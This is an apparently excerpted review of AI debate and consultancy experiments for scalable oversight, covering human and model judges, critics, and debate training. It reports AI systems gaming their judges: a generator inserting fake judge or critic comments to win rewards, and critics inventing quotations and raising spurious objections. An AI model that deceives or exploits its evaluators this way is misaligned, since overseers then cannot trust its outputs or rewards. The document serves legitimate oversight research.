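The researchers wanted about half of each group to have a false general belief, and where necessary removed people at random to get closer to that. They also wrote each false specific statement to fit the false general belief, so someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will naturally choose the statement about exploratory research. In the debate group, the 45 people with a false general belief were right about the specific question 20% of the time. The 47 with a true one were right only 62% of the time, so the group's average was below 50%.

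This makes the gain look larger than it might otherwise have been. If everyone had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. But with coin tosses, people who started out right would have changed their answers as often as people who started out wrong. Instead, 35% of those who were wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who were right, so the debates did more than make people guess.

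By the same calculation, consultancy corrected 41% of the people who started out wrong, about as many as debate did, but it also misled 44% of those who started out right. Debate's advantage seems to have been mainly that the opponent kept people who already had the right answer from being misled.

#### How good is 57.6%?

The 58% accuracy after debate is too low to rely on. If a developer trained an AI on these verdicts, 42 out of every 100 would reward the debater with the false statement. Because only 92 people took part, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate improved these people's answers, but not that it made them more accurate than guessing. The final 9-point gap between debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance in groups of this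 size.

People with a false general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%, but most of them still chose the wrong answer.

The questions were also easier than many that matter. They were about plain facts, and a quick search for "Concorde" would have settled the one about supersonic flight. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them. On the other hand, each person read just one short debate, with at most 100 words per AI per round, and had no training as a judge, while Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice.

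#### Several judges instead of one

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote might be more reliable than a single judge. Carro and colleagues tested this after their experiment by sorting participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and working out how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Unlike the result for single judges, this is probably better than guessing.

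Voting works by cancelling out independent mistakes. If judges were right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote among about 70 of them would be right 90% of the time. But people who share a false belief tend to make the same mistake. In groups where most members had a true general belief, the weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time after the debate. Where most had a false one, it was right 44.4% of the time, and adding more people with the same belief could lower that further.

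Group discussion didn't improve accuracy either. Some participants discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

Confidence was a somewhat better guide. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy was 75%, but this excluded more than 70% of the verdicts.

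#### Does the correction carry over to other questions?

If a debate really changes what someone believes about supersonic flight, it should help them answer other questions on the subject. Another 89 people therefore read a debate on one question and then answered a different one. Those who had read about American policy in the 1970s might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

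They were right 50.6% of the time on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second, after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, noting that the final score was almost the same as in the main debate group. But the result is compatible with both full transfer and no transfer. The 58.4% score was not significantly better than chance, and the second question may have been easier than the first. The experiment was also too small to rule out a difference of 13 to 15 points, in either direction, between the two groups' final scores.

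### Judges who already believe something

Carro and colleagues chose obscure topics partly because people hold weak opinions about them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues used COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people have strong views, and grouped judges by whether their beliefs were mainstream or sceptical. Debate helped human judges in that study too, but according to Carro and colleagues the gains were smaller than in their own, where judges started from a lower level. Strong beliefs may make people harder to correct, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show this.

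A judge can also form a belief from the AI's own answer. In two experiments on this, Recchia and colleagues told participants that the AI was usually, but not always, correct. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language that hardly anyone speaks.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to an AI model and then answered again. The researchers had asked the AI every question beforehand and gave each participant three it had got right and one it had got wrong. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after. If they had copied the AI's original answers, they would have scored 75%.

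Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI had been wrong, a detection rate of 37.5%. Even that overstates their ability to detect errors, because in 20 of the 72 the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the AI to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several replies. When the AI had been right, participants answered correctly about 82% of the time, so they also rejected many correct answers.

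Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did significantly better on the questions the AI had got wrong, with no clear loss on the rest. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

The second experiment gave people much more time. The 106 participants, all freelancers, each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read the AI's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, written by the same AI. Some could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

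People with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, so neither group beat the AI's own 75%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the AI's suggestions were likely to help. After their research, people were on average more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. Someone who finds that three of the AI's claims are true may become more confident in its conclusion, even though the mistake is in the fourth. This is plausible, but what people found online may have seemed to support the wrong answer even without that bias. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need a large comparison group that did the same research without first seeing the AI's answer, but theirs had only ten people. Those ten also averaged 73%, though two of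 them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Debate beat consultancy in several of these experiments, but the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In 2024, the researcher Fabien Roger argued for open consultancy, in which the AI chooses its own answer, as a stronger comparison. If the AI is usually right, a judge who trusts it will usually be right too.

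Michael and colleagues' results give an idea of how much this matters. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Since judges were right 74% of the time overall, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was. Suppose that judges keep behaving like this, and that debate always gives them 84%, while the AI becomes more accurate:

| How often the AI's own answer is right | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Accepting every answer |
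|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 84% | 50% |
| 75% | 81% | 84% | 75% |
| 90% | 85% | 84% | 90% |

With an AI that is right 90% of the time, debate loses its lead, and the judge would do best to accept everything. But overall accuracy hides the errors. On the same assumptions, the judge would reject 84% of the AI's wrong answers after a debate and 60% after a consultancy. If the purpose is to catch mistakes, debate is still better. (Real judges would probably trust a more accurate AI more, which would help them with its right answers and hurt them with its wrong ones.)

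Which form of consultancy to compare with debate therefore depends on the question. Open consultancy is much closer to asking a deployed assistant about ibuprofen. The assistant chooses its own answer, nobody argues against it, and the user has usually found it reliable before. Standard consultancy is a poor guide to whether a debate would improve on that.

Standard consultancy makes more sense as a test of training. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which an AI has learned to argue well for false answers because raters can't tell them from true ones. Having the AI argue for the right answer half of the time also stops its general accuracy from hiding the judge's failures. But a test of training should use realistic debates too, and in Irving and colleagues' proposal neither AI has to lie. Both choose their own answers and may agree. The experiments assign one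 AI the wrong answer, so they test whether judges can recognise the truth but not whether training would make the AIs tell it.

The AI's training matters even when it chooses which answer to argue for. Roger's version of open consultancy trains the AI on how convincing the evaluator finds it. Recchia and colleagues used ordinary models without this training, and their participants still couldn't beat the AI alone. Wen and colleagues' raters missed many more errors after a model was trained than before, which suggests that an AI trained as Roger describes could be considerably harder to judge.

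When they published in July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no experiment in which any oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading AI model as the consultant. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't fill this gap, because their consultant also had to argue for assigned answers. Filling it would take judges who don't know the subject and an AI that has been trained to convince people and picks its own answers. The experiment would also have to report how often judges caught the AI's mistakes, separately from their overall accuracy.

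## Debate and consultancy experiments with weaker AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace them with an AI model that is weaker than the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) to save money and try more variations. Their study used about five million calls to AI models. Carro and colleagues collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models.

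Model judges are also worth studying because developers may use them in practice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of AI to supply the rewards for training the next. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for anyone to read quickly enough. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

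A weak model is an odd substitute for an unskilled person, though. It was trained on an enormous amount of text, so it may already be able to answer the question without help. It often comes from the same family as the debaters and may make the same mistakes. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, which gives them little training in judging debates.

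### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the debates about supersonic flight and other obscure topics that had helped human judges.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
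| Gemma 3 4B (a small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Debate was also no better than consultancy for Claude Sonnet 4, the one model that judged both.

Most of these models knew the answers before they read anything, so a debate could add little. To get judges who didn't know, the researchers instructed the models to hold either a true general belief or a false one, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The accuracy of people with a false belief had risen from 20% to 44%.

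This result is hard to interpret because each model had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction, whereas people who have never heard of Concorde aren't playing a part.

Adding more judges didn't help the models as it had helped people. Voting among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 brought no significant gain, and making three copies discuss the question until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. When the copies didn't have to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Discussion helped panels of seven that mixed different models, probably because their mistakes overlapped less.

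A model's verdict is therefore a poor forecast of a person's, whether debate helps the model or not.

### Debate compared with a judge who gets no help

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues covered nine sets of questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges ranged from a small open model to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer, but that form of consultancy is a weak baseline, as it was with human judges.

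A judge answering the question alone is a more demanding baseline. When the questions were about a text the judge couldn't see, debate beat this baseline for every judge except the weakest, though giving the judge the text worked better than debate.

On the mathematics, logic and science questions, where nothing was hidden from the judge, the advantage mostly disappeared. Debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The smallest judge did worse with a debate than without one, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Much of debate's success in earlier experiments may therefore have come from giving judges quotations from a text they couldn't see.

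Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at the cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judges, that answer was right 84% of the time. In open consultancy, the judges tended to accept it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, the judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

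Overall accuracy hid this benefit. It was about the same for the strongest judge, and lower with an opponent for the weaker ones.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In those debates, the opponent had to attack right answers as well as wrong ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic decide for itself:

1. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem.
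2. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and either agrees or disagrees with it.
3. Both argue for their positions over two rounds.
4. A weaker model reads the exchange and decides whether the solution is right.

The comparison condition was open consultancy, which had the same proposer but no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule and produce a grid that exactly matches a hidden answer.

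The judge could see the problem and the whole solution, so its disadvantage was in skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%. On the programming tasks, the debaters were about 9 to 13 percentage points ahead of their judges.

#### What macro-F1 measures

Since plain accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything, Elasky and colleagues used a score called macro-F1, which starts from two quantities. Precision is the share of the solutions the judge called right that really were right. Recall is the share of the right solutions that the judge called right. F1 combines them:

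F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers calculated F1 separately for the verdicts "right" and "wrong", then averaged the two to get macro-F1. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 100. For "right", precision is 0.6 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.75. For "wrong", F1 is 0 because the judge never gives that verdict. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.375, even though the judge is 60% accurate.

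| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.741 | 0.739 |

The first three pairings gained 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1), and the other two showed no statistically significant gain. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points.

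The researchers later extended the work in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). A commenter on that paper objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who gives both verdicts about equally often, even if the judge is guessing. The researchers replied with other measures, including plain accuracy, which had risen by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three pairings that gained.

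For the larger Qwen pair, the average of the judge's detection rate and the share of correct programs it accepted rose by 14.3 points. The share accepted hardly changed, so the detection rate must have risen by roughly 28 points, a large improvement of the kind that matters most for training.

#### Checking the critic or taking its word

Elasky and colleagues explain the two failures by saying that criticism helps the judge only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the criticism instead of taking it on trust.

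In both failed pairings, the critic did no better than a judge who had only read the solution. In all five, the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage doesn't explain why two pairings failed.

To see whether judges checked anything, the researchers looked for the judge's own working in cases where it had reached the right verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges had checked at least 88% of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. With a critic present, these judges often just summarised the critic's argument.

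With only five pairings, and both conditions failing in the same two, the experiment can't show which condition matters more. It is also unclear how much the checking achieved. The larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right but only 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop may be because critics make mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly agreeing with a better critic without really checking it.

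The follow-up also added mathematics problems, which show why it is worth including a judge who sees the solution but no arguments. For the gpt-oss pair, the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 with only the solution. The consultant's arguments had made the judge worse, and debate had only avoided that harm. In the three original successes, however, debate beat the judge who saw only the solution by 15 to 19 points.

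Rebuttals did not measurably help the judge. A judge that saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as one that read the full debate, and in the successful pairings the two judges gave the same verdict at least 94% of the time. If this holds elsewhere, a developer can use one good critique instead of a full debate.

#### Would this work for a person?

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the interactive proofs for users, point out that someone deciding whether to accept an assistant's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy. Asking a second assistant to criticise the answer would add the critic. The two conditions may apply to people as well, but this is only a hypothesis, since Elasky and colleagues had no human judges.

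The person with the headache would easily meet the first condition, because a good assistant is much better than they are at spotting errors about ibuprofen. The second condition is harder to meet. If the critic says that the timing advice depends on whether the aspirin is coated, the person can look at the box, but if it says that the two drugs compete for a binding site, they can only decide whether to believe it.

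If the hypothesis is right, a critic helps a lay user most when it turns its objection into something the user can look up or try. For example, a code critic can give an input that makes the program fail.

### Training against a judge that can be fooled

These experiments used existing models as debaters and did not train them to win. This matters because a model trained on a judge's verdicts also learns the judge's weaknesses.

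In an encouraging early result, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that AI judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win debates. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and measured whether debate training makes a model better at the task itself. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with an AI model supplying the verdicts. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Their method, for competition-style mathematics problems, was:

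1. The generator writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it and argues that it is wrong. One model plays both roles, with different instructions.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
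5. Training updates the model in both roles. The judge is frozen, which means that it never changes.

The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
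| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Ground truth | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and perfect ones, but the gap was under five points to begin with. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, so the evidence for the difference is weaker than the reported probability of 99.9% suggests.

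Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising after its accuracy peaked and began to fall, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked, so preventing that decline matters more than gaining two extra points.

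The generator fooled the judge with crude tricks. It learned to insert comments into its solutions that looked as if the judge or the critic had written them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Kenton and colleagues tried two less demanding remedies, and both failed. In one, the generator had to number the steps of its solution. In the other, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one, much as raters do in RLHF. The generator learned to exploit these comparisons even faster than verdicts on single solutions, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

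#### Why the critic had a word limit

In the first trials, critiques had no length limit. They grew longer, the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured length, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, which kept the contest balanced enough for training to work.

The limit has a drawback, because a subtle mistake can take more than 150 words to explain to someone who doesn't see it. It also did not make the critic honest. In most runs the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received no reward for agreeing, and by the end it rarely agreed. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled over the wording of problems.

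Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind this, because the developer would keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a lawyer arguing one side as strongly as possible. This makes sense for training, but such a critic would be bad to offer a user. The person with the headache wants to know whether the advice is wrong, and this critic would nearly always say that it is.

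Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. A generator can improve even when the judge is often wrong. Suppose harsh criticism leads a judge to accept only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but the generator is still three times as likely to be rewarded for a correct solution as for a wrong one.

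Kenton and colleagues think the two experiments differ partly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems that their model could mostly solve already, then limited its private reasoning to leave room for improvement. But they also say that debate training probably leads to fooling the judge unless something restrains the debaters. So the good result depends on finding the right restraint for a particular judge, and it's unclear how a developer would do that on a task with no answer key.

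#### Weaker judges and rebuttals

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic behaved worse, inventing quotations from the solution and writing in capitals, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the generator reply in a third turn helped a lot. The weakened judge then produced a generator nearly as accurate as the normal judge did with two turns. The extra turn did not help the normal judge.

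Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found something similar using an imitation of training that takes less compute. For each question, the researchers generated many solutions and critiques and picked the solutions the judge rated highest. On programming questions, picking more selectively produced worse solutions when the judge saw no critique, and adding a critic fixed this. Adding rebuttals as well helped on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Picking the most damaging critiques was not clearly better than using ordinary ones, though the main experiments covered only 28 questions.

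This seems to conflict with the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals add nothing. One possible explanation is that the judges differed in how much they could work out alone. Arcadia Alignment's judges had to give a verdict immediately, without reasoning, much like the weakened judge in the Google DeepMind experiment. Judges may need a rebuttal only when they can't check a critique themselves, because then somebody has to point out that the quotation is invented. If so, rebuttals might matter more to a lay user than the results with capable judges suggest.

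Another Google DeepMind experiment is less encouraging for people who can't check an AI's answers. The researchers used the right answers to train a critic directly. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suggest the judge may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

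### Letting the experts settle it between themselves

If a weak judge can't follow an argument between experts, the experts could try to resolve it first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave pairs of strong models difficult exam questions and kept 620 cases in which they disagreed and one of them was right. They compared two procedures. In debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific point they disagreed about, and after each exchange either one could switch to the other's answer. A much weaker model gave the final verdict.

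| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Each expert's case, made separately | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

One of the two experts was always right, so picking one at random would have scored 50%. On average, then, these judges got nothing from the debate beyond a shortlist of two answers. They did better when the experts didn't respond to each other.

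The 62.1% mainly measures how often the two expert models persuaded each other of the correct answer, and is little evidence of the judge's ability. The experts ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases that the researchers analysed, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, but the judge would have needed to know which model was better.

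The gain over debate also varied between the two pairs of experts, averaging 21 points for one pair and 4 for the other. A stronger judge did slightly better with debate, presumably because it could follow the arguments.

The danger for a user is what Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, in which the expert who was right gives way and both settle on the wrong answer. A user who had seen the original disagreement would at least have had a reason to ask a pharmacist. The test also left out questions on which both experts started with the same wrong answer, where a user gets no warning.

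### Scoring a protocol by what it rewards

The choice of comparison changed the conclusion in several of these experiments. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes to avoid this problem by measuring how much better an AI scores with the judge when it tells the truth than when it lies.

Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_F the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that instead. The score is:

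agent score difference = log p_T − log p_F

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything has p_T = p_F = 1 and scores 0, however accurate the AI is.

This is close to the detection rate, d. In the approval formula from the theory above, telling the truth is worth an extra d. If the judge also rejects a share f of right answers, telling the truth is worth only d − f. A critic who raises d and f by the same amount therefore gives the AI no additional reason to be honest.

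Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their score on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Debate did best, while consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone and rewarding the AI for agreeing with that answer. Consultancy also did worse than showing the judge a single argument without letting it ask questions, so questioning the AI seems to have made this judge easier to mislead. The experiment was small and the judge weak, but the result is relevant to lay users because questioning an assistant is the main way they can check it.

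Disagreement resolution could do much worse on this measure than its accuracy suggests. A judge who accepts nearly every answer the experts agree on rewards them as much for agreeing on a false answer as for agreeing on a true one. Jiang and colleagues' protocol depends on their assumption that the experts are honest.

The benchmark has its own weakness, because its liars are ordinary models that the researchers instructed to argue for the wrong answer, and training can produce more inventive liars. For example, the critic in the Google DeepMind experiment made up quotations without being told to, even though its instructions in most runs called it an "Honest Broker".
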